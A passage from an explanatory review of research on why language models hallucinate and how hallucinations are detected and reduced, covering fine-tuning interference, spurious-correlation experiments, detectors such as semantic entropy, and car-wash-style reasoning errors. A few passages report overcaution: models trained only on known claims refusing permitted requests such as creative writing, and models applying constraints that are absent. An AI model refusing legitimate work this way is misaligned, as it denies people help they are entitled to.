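The formula does less well when the number of facts also varies. If we take the measured similarities as the overlaps, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places cannot give more than 10,000, because an overlap cannot exceed 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a fall of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Perhaps the similarity measured at the model's last layer overstates the overlap that matters. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and it seems best to treat it as a description of the mechanism that cannot yet be used for calculation.

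### Freezing parameters and self-distillation

Developers who only want to teach a model a format or style can prevent it from learning new facts by leaving some of its parameters unchanged (frozen) during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tried training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Self-distillation is for developers who do want the new facts. The researchers first train the model briefly on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. They then train on the full data with an extra penalty:

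total loss = loss on the training text + λ × (difference between the model's predictions and the copy's)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the penalty discourages any change to its predictions beyond what that requires.

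| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the fall from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many of the new facts. Methods that limit how far the parameters can move did much worse, with at most 83.4% of the held-out facts still correct. The self-distillation penalty works almost as well when it covers only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it has no effect when it covers 76 random tokens. This suggests that the penalty works mainly by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy ahead of Greece.

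Freezing is less dependable. In the two larger models, training all the attention layers still allowed enough new learning to cause damage, so the researchers had to train only one part of the attention mechanism.

Half of the controlled data consists of unknown facts, which is unusual. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with normal fine-tuning and by 1.7 with self-distillation. From the model's starting accuracy, the drop with normal fine-tuning was only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. The model's responses were about equally good with either method.

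### Similar wording

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a different mechanism, in which learning new facts makes the model attend less to the name in a question and more to the words around it. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and trained a small Qwen model on the facts about 2,000 of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about people from that group, except that for one type of fact, such as the subject of study, every question was about someone outside the group. Its accuracy on that type of fact fell by more than half for the people it had originally been trained on.

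Attention to the name fell along with accuracy, but the evidence that the first drop caused the second is mixed. Forcing the attention layers to keep their earlier output prevented much of the damage, but on some tests accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell just as far when the attention parameters were frozen. The damage can therefore occur without changes to those parameters, although attention itself can still shift because its input changes.

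Dang and colleagues also varied the wording of reasoning questions. After training on unknown people, accuracy fell by 26% on the same task. It fell by 17% to 19% on new versions with similar wording and by 6% to 7% on versions with different wording. Whether the meaning stayed the same made little difference. This is consistent with the Bergadena result, where Kaplan and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the name. In both cases, the damage was greater when the test was more like the training examples.

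Their remedy is to put some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. The same examples in shuffled order worked less well.

### Training only on what the model knows

Another approach is to remove unknown facts from the fine-tuning data, as Gekhman and colleagues did with short questions. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the long responses used to train assistants. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a helper model splits each response into single claims and writes five questions about each claim. The model to be fine-tuned answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The helper model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims,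 or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 3,468 original or rewritten responses, then asked it for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects. The table shows the number of refusals, claims supported by evidence, and unsupported claims. The number of unsupported claims is calculated from the published percentages.

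| Test | Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | About 9,000 |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | About 2,000 |
| Other subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | About 2,460 |
| Other subjects | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | About 1,160 |

Fine-tuning on the rewritten data removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims in biographies, but also half of the supported ones. The study's main score for biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4. This overstates the improvement because the score counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. Without refusals, the average score is about 52, and the people the model still wrote about were probably easier to write about.

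In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training responses but kept the prompts and the number of refusals (302) the same. The model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies when trained on only known claims, 13 when half the claims were unknown, and 4 when all of them were. The unknown claims themselves therefore seem to have taught the model to answer regardless.

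This is compatible with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, whose test questions were all ones that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Interference explains why it started to get them wrong. Becker and colleagues mostly measured what a model does when it knows little about a person, and in that case it does appear to have the habit that Gekhman and colleagues suspected. Self-distillation might not reduce this habit, since it keeps the model close to a copy that has only seen questions with answers.

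Training on known claims also made the model refuse too much. On questions about concepts that do not exist, it declined to answer 66% instead of 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were on questions it should have answered. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

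## Surnames, birthplaces and errors that detectors miss

Checking a chatbot's answers with a program and training a model to decline to answer both depend on a measurable difference between what the model knows and what it makes up. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a spurious correlation, a statistical link that does not settle the individual case, can hide that difference. For example, many people whose surname ends in "-kov" were born in Russia, but a particular Volkov may have been born elsewhere.

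### Twenty thousand invented people

Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a three-part name and six facts: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and employer's city. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey, and works for UnitedHealth Group. The researchers trained small models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people, worded in 50 different ways, and fine-tuned them on questions about 5,000 of the same people.

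Each surname has an assigned value for a fact such as birthplace. The generator gives a person the value assigned to their surname with probability ρ and otherwise picks at random from all possible values. The researchers could therefore strengthen the correlation by raising ρ without changing anything else.

In an invented example, there are 100 possible cities and the surname Howell goes with Camden. At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the city, so a Howell who is absent from the model's training data has a 1% chance of coming from Camden. At ρ = 0.9, the chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100, or 90.1%, and every other city has a 0.1% chance. A well-calibrated model should give every city the same probability in the first case and give Camden about 90% in the second, although its training data contains nothing about this person.

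So the high confidence does not require a fault in training. If the person came from the same generator, the guess would be right nine times out of ten, and under Kalai and colleagues' penalty for t = 0.75 the model should give it. The model over-generalises by stating the guess as a fact about this particular Howell, in the same words it would use for someone it had read about.

### What the detectors measure

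To compare five detectors, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training data and made a double of each by changing the middle name, so that Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Irene Howell. They then asked the model where each person was born. The doubles do not exist, so any birthplace the model gave for them counted as a hallucination.

| Detector | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer, on average |
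| Logit entropy | How widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens |
| Window entropy | The same spread within a short stretch of text, to catch a brief burst of uncertainty |
| Attention score | How strongly each token attends to itself, combined over the text |
| Linear probe | Whether a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, can recognise a hallucination from the model's internal state |

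The Howell example shows why the correlation is a problem for probability-based measures. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over the 100 cities, and it is zero when the model is certain.

| | Howell the model has memorised | Unseen Howell, ρ = 0 | Unseen Howell, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Camden" | 99% | 1% | 90.1% |
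| Perplexity of "Camden" | 1.01 | 100 | 1.11 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 4.61 | 0.78 |

At ρ = 0, the unseen Howell is easy to tell from the memorised one. At ρ = 0.9, a cut-off between 1.01 and 1.11 would still separate them if the model's confidence were the same for everyone it had memorised, but it varies from person to person, and that variation can easily hide such a small gap.

In the experiment, some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but every method became less accurate as ρ rose, and most were no longer reliable at 0.9. Accuracy fell even for the linear probe, which can use any information in the internal state that a simple classifier can read.

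The same decline appeared in a second experiment, which used entirely new people instead of changing only the middle name. That change leaves most of the name intact, which might confuse a model even without a correlation. For the second experiment, the researchers continued pretraining SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture of web pages and the invented biographies.

As ρ rose, the model also more often made the error of giving invented people the birthplace assigned to their surname. Because the researchers had planted this correlation, the result is good evidence that it caused the errors. A correlation in style had a similar effect. When one type of question usually came in one fixed wording, perplexity went from separating the two groups almost perfectly to separating them badly.

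One objection is that the test measures how well detectors distinguish familiar people from invented ones, which is a narrower task than distinguishing true answers from false ones. It provides little evidence about whether detectors can catch wrong answers about people the model has read about.

### Teaching the model to decline

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal training, in which they added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 other unknown people. The names of both groups came from the same distribution, so the models could not decline just because a name looked odd.

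As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people, meaning those in the training data. They almost never gave a false answer about a known person, so nearly all the lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know". One would expect both kinds of mistake if the models could no longer tell known people from unknown ones.

The training loss may explain this, although the researchers did not test that explanation. A model that has learned the surname pattern but memorised no individuals has an average loss on the birthplace of 4.61 at ρ = 0 and 0.78 at ρ = 0.9 (the entropies in the table above). Memorising individuals thus lowers the loss much less when the surname already predicts most birthplaces. The model may therefore store less about each person and have less information for recognising them.

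Increasing the model's size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help, though this is a limited test of scale because the largest current models are hundreds of times bigger. Even at ρ = 0, teaching the model to decline questions about one type of fact had almost no effect on how it responded to questions about other types.

### Real models and shared Wikipedia articles

Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model. To test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the researchers used questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and estimated how closely the subject of each question was linked to the model's answer. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then counted the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in the question, those that mention the answer, and those that mention both:

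J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

If 900 articles mention one term, 200 mention the other and 80 mention both, the terms' Jaccard similarity, J, is 80/1,020, or about 0.078.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery" (ACM). The similarity between "computer scientist" and the ACM is 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the general link between the profession and the ACM overrode the fact about Adve. However, her name is also more closely linked to the ACM (0.0006) than to the Academy (0.0002), so the profession may not be the whole explanation.

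The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by similarity. In the groups with higher similarity, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. For the two open models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, the detectors also got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as similarity rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest similarity.

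This shows that errors are harder to detect when the question and the answer are closely associated, but the association need not be spurious, because true answers also tend to share articles with their subjects. J also differs from ρ, which runs only from surname to birthplace. For example, nearly every article about a small French village mentions France, so the village predicts the country almost perfectly, but J is tiny because so many other articles mention France. Wikipedia is also only a small part of these models' training data, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are.

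### Errors that start from the name

A more direct approach is to measure the association inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two open models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of real people, then blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the answer. They classed a wrong answer as driven by associations with the name if blocking this attention changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. They give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he lived for many years.

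The table shows how well four measures separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B (guessing would score 0.5).

| Measure | Errors not driven by the name | Errors driven by the name |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the internal state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| How often people view the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

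Some of this follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they defined one group by its resemblance to correct answers. But that group also resembled correct answers in parts of the model that the researchers did not use for sorting, such as the internal state at the name.

Refusal training showed a similar split. After training on errors that were not driven by the name, the model declined 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% when it was trained and tested on name-driven errors. This resembles the result for invented surnames, but here the people were real and nobody had planted the associations.

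The finding seems to conflict with *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, in which internal states did differ between correct and incorrect recall. They could both be right, because only 16% of Llama's errors were driven by the name, and a classifier that missed all of those could still do well overall. Name-driven errors make up a larger share for famous people. In Cheang and colleagues' popularity groups, they were about 29% of errors among the most viewed third of cases and about 1% among the least viewed.

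### Why a model that generalises is hard to check

Wang and colleagues also analysed the problem mathematically, using a much simpler learner than a language model. Each person is a point on a sphere, and the answer is either +1 or −1, like a choice between two birthplaces. In a region covering roughly a share ρ of the sphere, a point's position predicts the answer 99% of the time. Everywhere else, the answer is random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, so the learner can only memorise it. The sign of the learner's output is its answer, and the size is its confidence. In the predictable region, the average answer is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 where +1 is the usual answer, and −0.98 where −1 is.

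How well confidence works as a check depends on how the learner handles the training examples:

- A learner that smooths over individual examples has a confidence of about 0.98 in the predictable region and close to 0 elsewhere, even for people it was trained on. It has learned the rule but cannot recall the facts that the rule does not cover.
- A learner that only memorises reproduces its training examples and outputs 0 for everyone else. Its hallucinations are trivial to detect, but it is useless on new cases.
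- A learner that fits every example and still generalises has a confidence of 1 for people it was trained on and about 0.98 for new people in the predictable region.

Large language models are most like the learner that does both. The theorem shows that, for this type of learner, any fixed cut-off below 0.98 fails to flag guesses about new people in the predictable region. The learner has to use the correlation to generalise, and using it makes its guesses confident.

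The theorem does not cover cut-offs between 0.98 and 1. In the idealised model, with enough data, a cut-off of 0.99 would separate the memorised people from the new ones. The theorem concerns only confidence, so it does not rule out a detector that uses other information. It applies to neural networks only through an approximation for extremely wide ones, although the researchers found the same decline in a small ordinary network.

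### Comparing repeated answers

The best-known detector based on repeated answers is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It samples ten answers to a question, and a second language model groups those that mean the same thing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, because in answer to the same question each implies the other. The score is

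SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. In a simpler version, P(c) is just the share of answers in the group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, a split of five, three and two scores 1.03, and ten different meanings score 2.30.

The method catches answers that change from one attempt to the next. Asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 to 0.70 for the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues call these arbitrary errors confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist under rewording.)

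They explicitly exclude systematic failures of generalisation, which include the surname errors. If the model samples ten birthplaces for an unseen Howell at ρ = 0, nearly all will differ and the score will be high. At ρ = 0.9, there is a 74% chance that at least nine of the ten are "Camden", which gives a score of 0.33 or less.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's first, wrong answer. On science and trivia questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It was bound to do poorly on the self-consistent errors, because it relies on disagreement between answers and these errors were selected for having none. Token probability doesn't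 rely on disagreement, so its low scores of 0.46 to 0.63 are more informative.

Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend holds, detectors that look for disagreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues did not investigate what caused the self-consistent errors, so some may come from falsehoods in the training data rather than from over-generalisation.

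*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that repeated errors are harder to detect even with a signal from a single run. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that in long answers, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series.

### Newer detectors

One remedy is to consult a second model. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to another language model and trained a classifier on the internal states of both models. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. This helps because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would probably help less with errors caused by a correlation that both models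 had learned from the same web pages.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, test how fragile an answer is. They compute the gradient, the adjustment that training would make to the model's last block if its answer were correct. Then they add slight random noise to the question's internal representation and compute the gradient again. The score is

S = (size of the original gradient) × (1 − similarity in direction between the two gradients)

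and a high S suggests a hallucination. On questions that a model answered consistently, the method separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

The reasoning behind Liew and colleagues' method may not hold for spurious correlations. They assume that true facts are stable because the model has met them in many contexts, while confident errors are isolated and brittle. The surname example reverses this, because the link between Howell and Camden recurs across many people, while the birthplace of an individual Howell is an isolated fact. The researchers concede that their method may flag rare true facts, and they did not test it on planted correlations.

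*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the misleading association itself. It finds the keyword that most affects the model's choice between two candidate answers, removes it and asks the question again. Without the keyword, the model often gives the correct answer if its original answer was wrong, and more often becomes undecided if it was right. The method scored 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model had the knowledge it needed.

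That condition limits its use here because, without the surname, a model that has never read about Gracie Irene Howell has no correct birthplace to recall. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, which could at least reveal that no record of such a person exists.

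## Wrong answers when the model knows the relevant facts

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and wants to wash their car should walk or drive there. All four recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

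*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, February 2026) then tested 53 models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. On a single try, 42 wrongly chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 varied. Most wrong answers included the explanation that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose driving, so the question is not trivial for people either.

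These models almost certainly know that a car wash needs a car. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. A more plausible explanation than missing knowledge is that the models over-generalised from training text in which short distances usually go with walking. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a set of questions for measuring how often errors come from missing knowledge and how often from knowledge that a model has but does not use.

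### Two similar scientists and one decisive fact

The larger part of TrapQA has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. Hu and colleagues took profiles of scientists linked to Wikipedia, removed the names and kept only pairs whose profiles were very similar. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people and added one fact that rules out exactly one of them. One description is of a prominent theoretical physicist who became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the correct answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize.

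Each question comes with two separate true-or-false checks on the fact that decides the answer, one for each scientist. Here the checks would be whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. A model that passes both checks and still chooses Einstein apparently had the knowledge it needed. The models could not search the web, but in an easier version of the test, the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles.

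| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong when both checks passed | Share of errors made with both checks passed | Wrong with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 2.0% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 2.6% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.6% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.3% | 53% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.56% | 6.0% | 45% | 0% |
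| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.9% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 19.0% | 61% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.23% | 34.5% | 55% | 3.38% |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had passed both checks. Guessing between the two names would be wrong half the time, so DeepSeek's 37% error rate is closer to guessing than to Gemini's result. DeepSeek without reasoning also rated its confidence at about 85 out of 100 on average, whether it was right or wrong.

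The share of errors with known facts is probably too high, because a model can pass a true-or-false check by luck. If it knew one of the two facts and guessed the other, it would pass both checks as often as it passed only one. GPT-5.2 on the low setting passed exactly one check on 394 questions and got 34% of those wrong. By this estimate, about 394 of its 2,502 double passes were lucky, and at the same error rate they would account for about 134 of the 198 errors in that group. The estimate is rough, since for Claude on the high setting it gives 107 errors from lucky passes, more than the 66 that Claude made. For Gemini on the low setting it gives only 16 of 57, so luck does not explain all the errors.

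The checks also give the model a hint by naming the relevant fact. Passing them shows that the model has stored the fact, but to answer the main question it must also recall the fact without being asked for it. Kim and colleagues' test for a semantic illusion is stricter because it rewords the question without adding a hint.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning helped some models much more than others. Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT-5.2 improved by only 1.5 points, and Gemini did slightly worse on its high setting.

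Reasoning mostly reduced Claude's errors on questions where it knew the relevant facts. Its error rate fell from 19% to under 3% when it passed both checks, but only from 40% to 29% when it failed at least one. This makes sense, since a reasoning chain lets the model write down what it knows about each person before comparing them, but cannot supply facts the model never learned.

It also suggests a simpler explanation for many of the errors. Without a chain, the model has to recall facts about two people and compare them before it writes a name. It may fail at this even if no habitual association favours the wrong person. The near-perfect results with profiles fit both explanations, because the model doesn't have to recall anything when it is given profiles. The scientist questions are therefore better evidence that the model fails to use what it knows than that it over-generalises.

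The problem extends beyond scientists. Hu and colleagues wrote another 1,500 questions in the same format, and GPT-5.2 got 7.2% of the questions about athletes wrong, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings.

### Everyday choices with a tempting wrong option

The other 500 questions resemble the car wash question. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a small tractor's drive belt under load, and the user can either bring the tractor or walk over without it. In another, the user can give a payroll office either an original toll receipt or a copy. Payroll only scans receipts, and the toll agency needs the original for a refund.

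Hu and colleagues took the tempting options from a large collection of people's word associations. GPT wrote scenarios around them, and Claude proofread the scenarios.

| Model | Wrong out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 182 | 36.4% |

The choice of questions raises these error rates. The researchers removed scenarios by hand if the tempting option was implausible or the deciding condition was "too explicit", and both kinds would have been easy. The other part of TrapQA keeps only very similar scientists, which also raises the rates. The percentages are useful for comparing models on hard questions, but they do not predict how often models make these errors in ordinary use.

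Some answers are also open to dispute. One question is about how to tell a busy projection operator where a spare cable is. The official answer is to use the show's chat instead of walking over, but a crew might reasonably do either. It is also hard to call "walk" a hallucination, because it is more poor advice than a false statement, and a model forced to choose between two options cannot abstain.

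### The model of competing paths

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a mathematical model. A prompt contains keys, which are cues such as "50 metres" or "car wash". Each key can lead to a task, meaning a type of problem the language model has learned to handle, such as choosing transport by distance. A key and a task together form a path to an answer. The probability of answer y to prompt z is a weighted sum over all paths:

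P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Only two paths matter in their analysis. The correct path (k\*, t\*) leads to the right answer y\*, here "drive", and the shortcut path (kₛ, tₛ) leads to the wrong answer yₛ, "walk". If π is how common a path is in the pretraining text, the theorem states that

P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1

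where ≳ means "at least approximately". The first fraction is above 1 because Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more common path. The second is at least 1 because they assume that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct path leads to its own. The wrong answer therefore gets the higher probability.

Nearly all the work is done by another assumption, which removes the prompt from the first fraction. Normally, the prompt would count as evidence:

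odds of the shortcut path = odds from pretraining × (fit of the prompt to the shortcut / fit of the prompt to the correct path)

Suppose that choosing transport by distance is four times as common in the training text as checking whether the car has to come along, so the odds start at 4 to 1 for walking. If the words "wash my car" fit the correct path ten times better, the odds become 4 to 10 and the model recommends driving. Hu and colleagues instead assume that once the prompt has presented both candidates, the rest of it does not change the odds, which stay at 4 to 1 for walking. Because the shortcut is defined as the path with the higher starting odds, this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

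A second theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.7 and "drive" 0.3, and an ideal model would give "drive" 1, the two differ by at least (0.7 − 0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The bound follows from the model's preference for the wrong answer and does not explain where that preference comes from.

Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail. They intend it for candidates that rarely appeared together in pretraining, so the model could not learn which one matters in which context. But they did not count how often any candidates appeared together, so nobody can tell in advance which questions the theorem covers. A more plausible version in their appendix lets the prompt multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor B. The shortcut is then guaranteed to outweigh the correct path only if it is more than B² times as common, which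 is 100 times if B is 10. Hu and colleagues do not estimate B for a real model.

### Famous scientists

Hu and colleagues found that every model on every setting had a lower error rate when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. The theorem predicts errors mainly in these cases, if fame is a fair measure of how common a scientist is in the training text. The fame score was based on the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 on the high setting got 8.2% of those wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest.

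One likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. Knowing that fact seems to matter most. When GPT-5.2 on the high setting passed only one check, it chose wrongly 46% of the time if it had failed the check on the wrong candidate and 32% if it had failed the check on the right candidate.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, job or institution, rather than a general preference for famous names. That could be true, but they did not measure how often such links appear in the training data. The experiments on knowledge overshadowing controlled this frequency, so they are much better evidence that frequency causes errors.

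### How far the prompt shifts the balance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did not set out to test TrapQA's assumption, but their experiment does so for the car wash. They took seven open models, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive s means the model prefers walking. The comparison case is a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is the right choice if the shop is near.

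In every model, s was lower for the car wash than for the other trip, by 2.0 to 10.1 on average, which divides the odds of walking by 7 to about 24,000. If the prompt did not shift the balance, s would be the same for both trips at any given distance. Other differences between the two scenarios may explain some of the gap, but the prompt does seem to shift the balance for this question.

The results fit the idea of competing paths better. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas a model that fully accounted for the need to bring the car would choose driving at every distance. The value of s fell with distance for the car wash much as it did for the coffee shop, but from a lower starting point.

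The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because its preference for walking was weaker than the other models' to begin with. Its s was only 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, and the car wash lowered s by about 2.5, making it negative.

Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the tempting cue in 19 other everyday scenarios. Across 14 models, accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one. This is better evidence of over-generalisation than TrapQA's error rates, because the researchers controlled the cue and the errors changed with it. It does not show how the models came to over-generalise, since the experiment did not vary their training data.

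### Constraints applied where they do not hold

A model can also answer "drive" without accounting for the car. It may tend to choose the more cautious option, and would then recommend driving even to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the right answer. They tested ten models as they were in July 2026. Here are the results for five of them and for the human raters who checked the scenarios.

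| | Missed a constraint that applied | Applied a constraint that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. This is also over-generalisation, but of the cautious rule. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and was one of the five models that always passed Wunderlich's test, but it was wrong on nearly a fifth of the scenarios that had no constraint. TrapQA scores each everyday question separately, so a low error rate there could partly reflect the same tendency to apply absent constraints.

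Errors like the car wash one were still common. When the hidden condition was that an object had to be present, the models missed it 27% of the time on average, compared with at most 8% for other conditions. They chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted.

Instructions in the prompt helped little. Li and colleagues told four models either to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction produced a clear improvement, which increased the difference between DeepSeek R1's choices in the two versions by four points. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 apply absent constraints more often and did not help it identify real ones.

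*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger effect on the original question. With a structured reasoning prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials and mentioned every time that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it chose driving in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. The model clearly had the knowledge, but whether it used it depended on the surrounding text. The trials did not include a version like the gift card one, where walking is right, so they don't show whether the structured reasoning prompt would also produce "drive" there.

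### Altered riddles

Altering a famous riddle can also make the learned answer wrong. In one riddle, a boy's father has just died in a crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. If the text instead says that the surgeon is the boy's father, there is no puzzle, but a model may still answer "his mother". The question about the dead cat in Schrödinger's box also altered a well-known problem in this way.

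*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered ones, mostly because they reproduced the stock solution or overcomplicated a simple question. Prompting the models to think in a structured way narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered questions that only looked like riddles. The models interpreted the altered questions more literally than the genuine ones, so they picked up on the change to some extent, but as with the car wash, often not enough to answer correctly.

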